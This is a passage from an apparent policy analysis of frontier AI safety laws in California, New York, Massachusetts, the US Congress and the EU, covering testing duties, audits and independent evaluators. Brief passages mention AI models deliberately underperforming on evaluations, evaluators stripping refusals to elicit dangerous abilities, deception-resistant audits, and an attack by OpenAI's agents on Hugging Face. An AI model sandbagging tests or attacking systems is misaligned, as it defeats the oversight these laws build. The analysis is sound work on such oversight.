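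These duties mostly require companies to describe their practices. A company must explain how it "approaches" the use of outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to hire any. A framework saying that the company consults outsiders when it sees a need would probably satisfy that requirement.

A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in its system card. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

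If Heron's developer were large enough for these duties to apply, it would have to summarize both the troubleshooting test and the uplift study. The summary could leave out how testers removed the model's refusals or how wide the confidence interval was. But the company would take a serious legal risk by publishing the 46% score without the later 57%, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The prohibition does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

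A large developer that makes such a statement, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though the prohibition on false statements does. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A finding that a company lied about its tests might cost it much more in lost customers and private lawsuits, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

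The "verify" half of the approach is weaker than the "trust" half. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send that version to the state. It also does not give any agency the job of repeating a test. Checking therefore depends heavily on whether the Attorney General is willing to investigate and whether employees, whom the law protects from retaliation, report problems.

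### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments substantially overhauled the law, which now closely follows California's in many respects.

In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck finds that the two laws require a framework to cover the same subjects and a release report to contain much the same content. New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one, a difference that Gluck thinks may not matter in practice. New York's penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation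 and $3 million for each later one, and a court can also order a company to comply. Large developers must register with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model.

Neither law prescribes a particular test. SB 53 does not mention benchmarks, red teaming or uplift studies, and it sets no minimum for a study's size or the effort testers put into elicitation. As Gluck points out, both laws leave open how much testing a company must do to comply.

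If the purpose is to learn, the state also needs a way to act on what it learns. California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year, but its recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, concern only the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. Changing what companies must report about their tests would require a new act. New York's regulator can make rules itself, which might let it respond sooner, though it would presumably have to stay within the limits of a disclosure law.

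### What legislators gave up

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. A developer would have had to assess whether a covered model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Examples of critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

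The April 2024 version of the bill, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' annual certifications and publish summaries of its findings. Legislators removed the division before the final vote.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so the important change was in what the law required. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047's penalties would have been much larger. For a first violation that caused harm or threatened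 public safety, it would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to $20 million if that computing cost $200 million.

SB 1047 did not name particular tests either. Developers would have chosen their own testing procedures, and a court could have decided later whether they had taken reasonable care. The state's ignorance about tests is therefore a good argument against a list of required tests, but a much weaker one against a duty of reasonable care. Supporters of disclosure can answer that a court in 2024 would have had little to judge a company's testing against, and that several years of published results might give courts a standard. SB 53 leaves ordinary negligence law in place. Its preamble says that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but the law does not create a duty to take it.

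Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. A mid-2025 version would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not require any. A California State Assembly analysis of other late changes lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a new exception for good-faith statements, and the removal of whistleblower protection for contractors.

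The audits were probably the largest loss. SB 53's strongest provision requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they have. If Heron's developer skipped a promised test, California might find out only from a whistleblower or after an accident. Illinois has since included audits in SB 315.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and to keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the fines, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*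 notes that the final law also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. However, the amended law adopted California's broader definition of harm, whereas the original counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a substantial factor in it.

Other states show a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study of AI bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding proposals won little support, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The realistic alternative to a disclosure law in 2025 may well have been no law. That was a good reason to vote for SB 53, but it does not show that disclosure is enough, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves call the law a first step.

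### What the proposed federal law would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, the draft would have turned the states' shared approach into a single federal framework. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

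The two representatives then turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. It had gone no further by September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require frameworks and release reports much like California's. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce would also have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would have to cover how developers set their thresholds and assess models against them. The bill doesn't name any tests, but the regulations could. Developers could still redact their release reports, but they would have to send the full versions to the Under Secretary, so at least one official could compare the two.

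The bill is narrower than SB 53 on false statements about risk, since SB 53 covers materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. The bill prohibits a statement in the release report only if the developer knows it is inaccurate or misleading. It separately penalizes false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that the very largest developers would file after an outside assessment.

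The FRONTIER Act would also require more than disclosure. Every "large" developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor could have no financial interest in the company, and its pay could not depend on its findings. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This definition would cover a heavily funded company with $60 million in revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its main duties.

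The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a federally licensed verification organization. The organization would judge at least every six months whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommended fixes, and regulations could make some fixes mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

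| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess a model before release | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly, but regulations could add one |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Power to stop a release because of risk | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No | Yes, if the risk is imminent |
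| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Whether federal law would replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The disclosure category expressly includes the results, methods and thresholds of tests. The word "new" leaves some doubt about laws already in force, but the bill's sponsors aimed the clause at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

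The clause does not mention whistleblower protections, so California's would probably survive. It also does not expressly cover a state law that requires developers to run a test but does not require them to disclose the result, though a court might find that such a law conflicts with the federal one.

The bill would give developers up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but its clause displacing state law has no such delay. If courts applied that clause to SB 53 at once, California could no longer penalize a company for breaking its framework, and no federal duty would replace the state one for some months. Congress could fix this by making both provisions take effect on the same day.

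Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). State testing rules still differ little, since New York copied most of California's law. Congress would have a stronger reason to displace state laws if states started to require different tests. But a federal law that left the state laws in place would create some duplication. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California and New York let companies substitute an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports. Companies would still have to meet each state's rules on frameworks as well as the federal ones.

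For someone who mainly wants better evidence about tests, the FRONTIER Act looks like a good trade if it passes with its audits and minimum requirements. If Congress removed those but kept the clause on state law, the country would have roughly the rules California has now, and states could no longer improve on them.

### Whether companies can comply with a weak framework

The main objection to a disclosure duty is that a company can comply by promising very little. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for thresholds, so Heron's developer could set its threshold at 90% instead of 50%. Heron's score of 57% would then fall below the threshold, and the developer could publish the score, release Heron without a filter and still comply with the law.

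The law may even give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises an uplift study with 100 participants breaks its framework if it recruits only 60, while a promise of "appropriate testing" contains almost nothing that the Attorney General could enforce. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to be less specific in its next framework.

Supporters reply that a weak framework would at least be public. Researchers, journalists and large customers could ask why one company's threshold is 90% when its competitors' are 50%. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly lower its standards. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices, so critics can compare it with them. If Heron later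 contributed to a disaster, the published threshold would help a court decide whether the company had been negligent.

This reply is fairly convincing for companies that care about their reputation with safety researchers. It is less convincing for a company that competes on price or speed, since its customers may never read its framework. Publicity also works poorly when developers use different tests, because a 90% threshold on an easy test may be stricter than a 50% threshold on a hard one.

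A better answer is that legislators can use the published frameworks to find weak points and then set minimum standards, as the FRONTIER Act would. Officials would then have to know what a good framework contains, and the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to decide. But even without choosing a test, officials could usefully require companies to state their thresholds in measurable terms, justify them, and report how hard their testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. Heron's developer would then have to defend its 90% threshold in public, and an auditor could check whether it had kept its promises. A disclosure duty would not, however, stop the developer from choosing a poor test and describing it accurately.

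## The case for a duty to test and to admit independent evaluators

Supporters of mandatory testing worry that a company could pick an easy test, report the result honestly, and score better than a rival that tested more thoroughly. They therefore want the law to require evaluations that meet a stated standard. They also want outsiders to examine the model, so that its developer is not the only judge of its safety.

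Requiring good tests largely means requiring developers to put effort into them. In the invented example, Heron's score rose from 31% to 57% as its developer tried harder. Each further attempt costs money and may delay the release, and often its only result is a more worrying score. If every competitor had to make the same effort, a company would gain much less by stopping early.

Outside evaluators would correct for bias as well as laziness. People who have spent a year building a model may read an ambiguous result generously without meaning to deceive anyone, and their employer has a lot of money at stake in the release. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, she warned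 that this can bias the results and limit how far they apply beyond a specific setting.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publication is not enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Supporters of disclosure would answer that outsiders can criticize whatever a company publishes, but an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement can also read what the developer rightly withholds from the public. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that could withstand deception. It finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

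A law can require tests without outsiders, or outsiders without specifying tests. The European Union has come closest to requiring both.

### What Article 55 of the AI Act requires

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, or red teaming. Providers must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use.

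The article creates a true duty to test, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lack. But it leaves the details open and does not mention outside evaluators. One of the EU AI Act's recitals refers to "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate, but recitals explain the law and do not create duties.

The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Providers can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55 until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duty.

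### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess its four named risks for every covered model, and to look for other systemic risks that a particular model might pose. A signatory therefore cannot leave biological risks out of its framework to avoid awkward results.

The Code requires the evaluations to be scientifically rigorous. A test must measure what the developer claims it measures, its result must apply outside the test, and another team must be able to reproduce it. The Code does not prescribe a particular benchmark or a number of participants for an uplift study.

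Its rules on elicitation are more useful. Signatories must reduce the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation effort must match what realistic attackers could manage. If attackers could remove Heron's refusals and give it search tools, its developer could not rely on the 31% or 46% results and would also have to run the test that produced 57%.

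Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It describes the evaluations and their results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are an easy and effective check. An official who saw Heron decline to answer four questions out of five would know at once that its 31% score reflected its refusals more than its knowledge.

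The AI Office should normally have the report by the time of release, although the Code lets a company that supplies an interim report submit the full version shortly afterward. The public gets less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europe therefore relies more than California does on an informed regulator rather than on informed critics.

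### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff, with two exceptions. One exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed. Heron did much better in biology than its predecessor, so its developer would struggle to use this exception for biological risk. A cheaper and weaker version of Heron might well qualify.

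The other exception applies when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters presumably had little choice, since without this exception the rule could block a release because no suitable evaluator was available. But the company runs the search and judges the candidates' qualifications, so a reluctant developer could qualify for the exception fairly easily. The AI Office would have to ask whom the company approached and why it turned them down.

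After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. This access must also cover the version with the fewest safeguards and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. These requirements address the complaint that outside evaluators mostly test what an ordinary customer can buy.

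### Who signed the Code and how the EU enforces it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had a point about outside evaluators, since Article 55 does not mention them. But refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from Article 55, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information.

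The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Through the AI Office, the Commission can now demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

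Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, which is enough to matter in a decision about a major release. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

The European regime is much stronger than California's, but its force depends a good deal on how strictly the AI Office reads phrases such as "state of the art". The office could accept whatever the large developers already do. To demand more, it would need staff who can tell a serious attempt to elicit a model's capabilities from a token one, and it would have to judge while the model is still new.

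### Auditing the company or evaluating the model

American states have been slower to require outside checks. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the law and that it was meant to set a baseline for a national standard. The yearly audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

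The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. An audit would catch a developer that skipped a promised uplift study, but it does not help much if the developer never promised one. Similarly, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had applied its 90% alarm line, whether or not 90% was a suitable threshold.

The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, and a separate evaluation by outsiders of how dangerous the models are. It began as an amendment by Senator Rush to an economic development bill, and the text appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

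| | Yearly audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer complied with the law? | How dangerous are its models? |
| Interval | Every year | At most 120 days |
| Access | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to questions |
| Publication | The developer publishes the auditor's report, with redactions | The evaluator publishes its own report, with redactions |

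CSIS sees an emerging consensus among states on published safety frameworks. Audits would extend that consensus by holding developers to their frameworks. Independent evaluations would depart from it, because the evaluator would not have to accept the developer's thresholds or choice of tests.

### How the Massachusetts evaluations would work

Each large developer would start by publishing a risk report, which it would renew at least every 180 days. The report would cover the company's released models and any materially more capable model it uses internally. It would have to contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk, which is a more demanding standard than a summary of test results.

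An independent evaluator would then make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk. It would also consider how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes other risks harder to control. Finally, it would review the company's report, including whether the redactions were appropriate, and state any disagreement with its claims. Heron's evaluator could run the troubleshooting questions with its own prompts, get 64%, and publish its opinion that the company had understated the danger.

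The developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and complete an evaluation at least every 120 days. A company that renewed its report every 120 days could meet both deadlines with about three evaluations a year, while one that waited the full 180 days between reports would probably need four.

These intervals are not tied to release dates. A company could release a new model a week after one evaluation and wait almost four months for the next, by which time millions of people might be using it. The amendment is therefore not strictly a duty to test before release, though evaluators would often see a model while it was still in internal use. It also guarantees evaluators access but sets no minimum level of effort. It has no equivalent of the EU Code's rules on elicitation, so a hurried evaluator could read the company's documents, run a few tests and sign.

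The rules on independence are stricter. An evaluator must be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management, and must certify this in writing to the developer and the state's attorney general before it starts work. The certificate must list the evaluator's funding sources and any other current or recent work for the developer. If the state has not arranged other funding, the developer may pay "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings.

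The ban on financial dependence is hard to reconcile with letting developers pay evaluators. A small evaluator that earned $2 million of its $3 million budget from one developer would seem to depend on it, even if the fee were ordinary. The attorney general would have to specify how much of an evaluator's budget may come from one developer.

The developer could also impose security rules, such as a ban on taking notes or a requirement to review documents on its premises. Some of these rules are sensible given what the documents contain, but a company could also use them to make the work slow and unpleasant. The amendment requires only that the rules for auditors be reasonable, and its wording for evaluators is likewise "reasonable security protocols".

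### Whether the proposal will become law

The Senate passed its version of the whole bill, S.3228, on 24 July 2026. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S.3228* (2026) records it as the earlier Senate text reprinted with amendments. MAPC, Greater Boston's regional planning agency, confirms in its *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) that section 164 includes Rush's 180-day risk reports and yearly audits. Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) confirms that the Senate also passed the requirements for 120-day evaluations and for publishing their findings. The more detailed rules on access, independence and pay come from the amendment as Rush offered it.

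The House had passed its own bill on 8 July by 148 votes to 2, without any provisions on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July. They were still talking on 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), which also reports that the House's chief negotiator, Representative Michlewitz, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference. Any bill still unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 will lapse.

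Governor Maura Healey did not include AI safeguards in the original proposal. MAPC notes that because the bill authorizes spending, the governor can veto individual sections, so she could strike the AI provisions and sign the rest.

The dates will need attention even if the provisions survive. The amendment would start evaluations on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify, which could be before the bill becomes law. Developers would have 180 days to publish a first risk report, and the attorney general would have a year to set qualifications for evaluators. The first evaluators might therefore start work before there is a risk report to review or an official standard for judging their competence.

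### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagree

Ryan reports that Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company wants states to adopt stricter rules until there is a federal standard. It may also expect to gain commercially, since a company that presents itself as careful benefits when its rivals must face the same scrutiny. That would be a reason to discount its enthusiasm a little, but it would not make the proposal worse.

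Google and OpenAI are on the other side, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The reasons that Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, gave Ryan concern speed and consistency. Fowler compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

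OpenAI warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worry legislators. Defenders are worse off when a good model arrives late. But the amendment does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come indirectly, from the time engineers spend answering questions or from a company's reluctance to release a model just before a critical report. A law that required an evaluation before each release would be more open to this objection, but it would also do more for safety.

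The engine comparison works better as an argument about how often to test. If a company's models have hardly changed in 120 days, a full evaluation will mostly repeat the last one. Massachusetts could borrow the EU's exception for similarly safe models and reserve evaluators for the cases that need them. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a yearly inspection could easily miss a whole generation of models.

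OpenAI also wants states to follow Illinois, arguing that differing rules cause "confusion". If ten states each demanded their own evaluation on their own schedule, the same few experts would have to write ten versions of one report. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting each other's evaluations. OpenAI and Google have both signed a European code that provides for outside evaluators, so they are unlikely to object to outside evaluation in principle.

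### Whether there are enough evaluators

Independent testing depends on having evaluators to do it, and the field is small. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the landscape for AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of outside verification also acknowledges that "a few independent labs" are making gradual progress without the science that serious oversight needs.

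If Massachusetts covered the five to eight companies that Brookings estimated for SB 53, and each needed three or four evaluations a year, there would be roughly 15 to 32 evaluations annually. Each evaluation would need people who understand biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and who are willing to forgo a developer's salary. The amendment would help specialists by letting several evaluators divide these subjects between them, but it would not increase the number of specialists.

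Reliable evaluation methods are also scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on similar grounds, because its evaluations and audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The paper treats the blueprint's duties as a sequence in which some things must be in place before others can work.

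This is a stronger argument for phasing a duty in than for waiting. Few people will train as evaluators, and few investors will pay for their laboratories, until developers have to hire them. The European think tank interface wants governments to support the market with grants and competitions, and also to build up public evaluators. Massachusetts would have its attorney general explore a licensing system and support new evaluation groups. These measures would take a few years, and the first reports would probably vary in quality.

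In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organizations by January 2028, The Next Web reports. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws help create a supply of qualified evaluators, but companies would still need a reason to use them.

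### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators usually work under contract to the companies they evaluate. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of the California laws, recalled evaluators saying that they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), an October CalMatters article carried by Lost Coast Outpost, includes this account. Without falsifying anything, an evaluator with that worry can leave out a criticism, soften a sentence or decline to investigate something the company would rather not discuss.

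Independent evaluators have trouble with funding as well as access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* observes that many assessors are small organizations, so they easily become dependent on the companies whose products they assess. Even a well-regarded evaluator may need a developer's help. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The Next Web notes that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

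That does not show METR went easy on OpenAI, and a company under investigation arguably should bear the cost. But an inquiry that depends on the company's voluntary support can go only as far as the company allows, and other companies may allow less.

Some groups depend less on developers. A member of Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote in a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. An evaluator with its own funding can risk being blunt, but it still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models unless a law gives it a right to them.

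The Massachusetts rule against paying for results would stop the most blatant abuse, but a developer could still choose its evaluator, and choose a friendlier one next time. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen, for example, audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001 and also earned large consulting fees from it. The amendment's better remedy is pooled or public funding, which depends on the legislature providing money. The amendment would also let the attorney general rate evaluators, partly on their record of finding real risks. Feedback from developers could also count towards the rating, which might reward evaluators for the tact that worries Bauer-Kahan.

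A public body could instead assign the evaluators and charge developers a fee to cover the cost. Evaluators would then not need to please developers to be hired again, though they would have to stay on good terms with the public body.

### Evaluators stationed inside companies

Some proposals, along the lines GovAI has set out, would place evaluators inside a company for long periods. CalMatters reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should require this.

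The main advantage of basing evaluators at the company is that they can follow a model from training to internal use and release. Visiting evaluators see the version the company has prepared, during weeks it knows about in advance. Evaluators who work on site could notice that the company had quietly dropped a test from the schedule, or ask an engineer why a score fell between two runs.

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would build on SB 53. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and again before releasing them. Large developers would also have to admit embedded evaluators assigned by the state. A state emergency agency could issue orders to contain a critical safety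 incident.

AB 1 defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model but sells almost nothing would be subject to AB 1's heavier duties but not SB 53's.

AB 1 would go further than the Massachusetts proposal. It would require a risk assessment when a company begins using a model internally and when it releases the model, because the model becomes more dangerous at those points. The state would also assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient one. The bill is newly introduced, and legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, so AB 1's final text may differ considerably.

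Embedding evaluators also creates risks. They would know enough to be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, so companies would reasonably insist on strict vetting. They might also come to share the company's views after months of working closely with the people whose work they judge. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants stay at one site. California could do the same if it had enough evaluators to rotate.

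## The case for government testing before release

An independent evaluator who concludes that a model is too dangerous can publish a warning, but the developer can still release the model. Supporters of government testing want a public body to test developers' most capable models before release and to have the power to hold them back. Two large developers now support some version of this.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. Developers would still run their own tests, qualified third parties would check them, and the government would test for the most consequential risks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Giella's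 *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (2026) quotes his complaint that the industry has created "a system that no one within it controls".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He now thinks the risks are clear, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. He wants a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which frontier models must undergo tests and audits and the government can block or reverse a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) would also let the government block risky training, but he rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

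### Secret knowledge and legal authority

Microsoft argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing the most advanced models. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, because US law keeps much of weapon design secret and a developer's staff generally may not hold the information needed to check a model's answers. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency's experts tested Claude models, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had jointly built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Governments also hold secret information about software, since intelligence agencies know of flaws that they have not disclosed.

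Governments have less of an advantage in testing for other risks. Biologists publish much of the knowledge that worries testers, and no agency is likely to have secret knowledge about how an AI system might escape human control. The people who know most about loss of control work at developers and at groups such as METR. Secret knowledge is therefore a good reason for governments to test for nuclear and cyber risks, but not obviously a reason to test for everything.

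Amodei's argument relies more on government authority. He would let either a government agency or private organizations under government inspection do the testing, as long as the government could act on the results. That power would matter most when a company already knows about a problem. If OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns before the Hugging Face attack, as the *New York Times* reported, it had the information but lacked a strong enough reason to act on it.

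### What CAISI gets from developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

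These agreements let officials evaluate models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so officials could test both the version of Heron that scored 46% and the one that scored 31%. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

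*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) notes that CAISI's earlier testing with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. But they did so voluntarily, and the agreements give CAISI no veto over a release.

The public learns fairly little from these tests. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four weeks after the model's release, they published a report on its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements includes no commitment to publish results.

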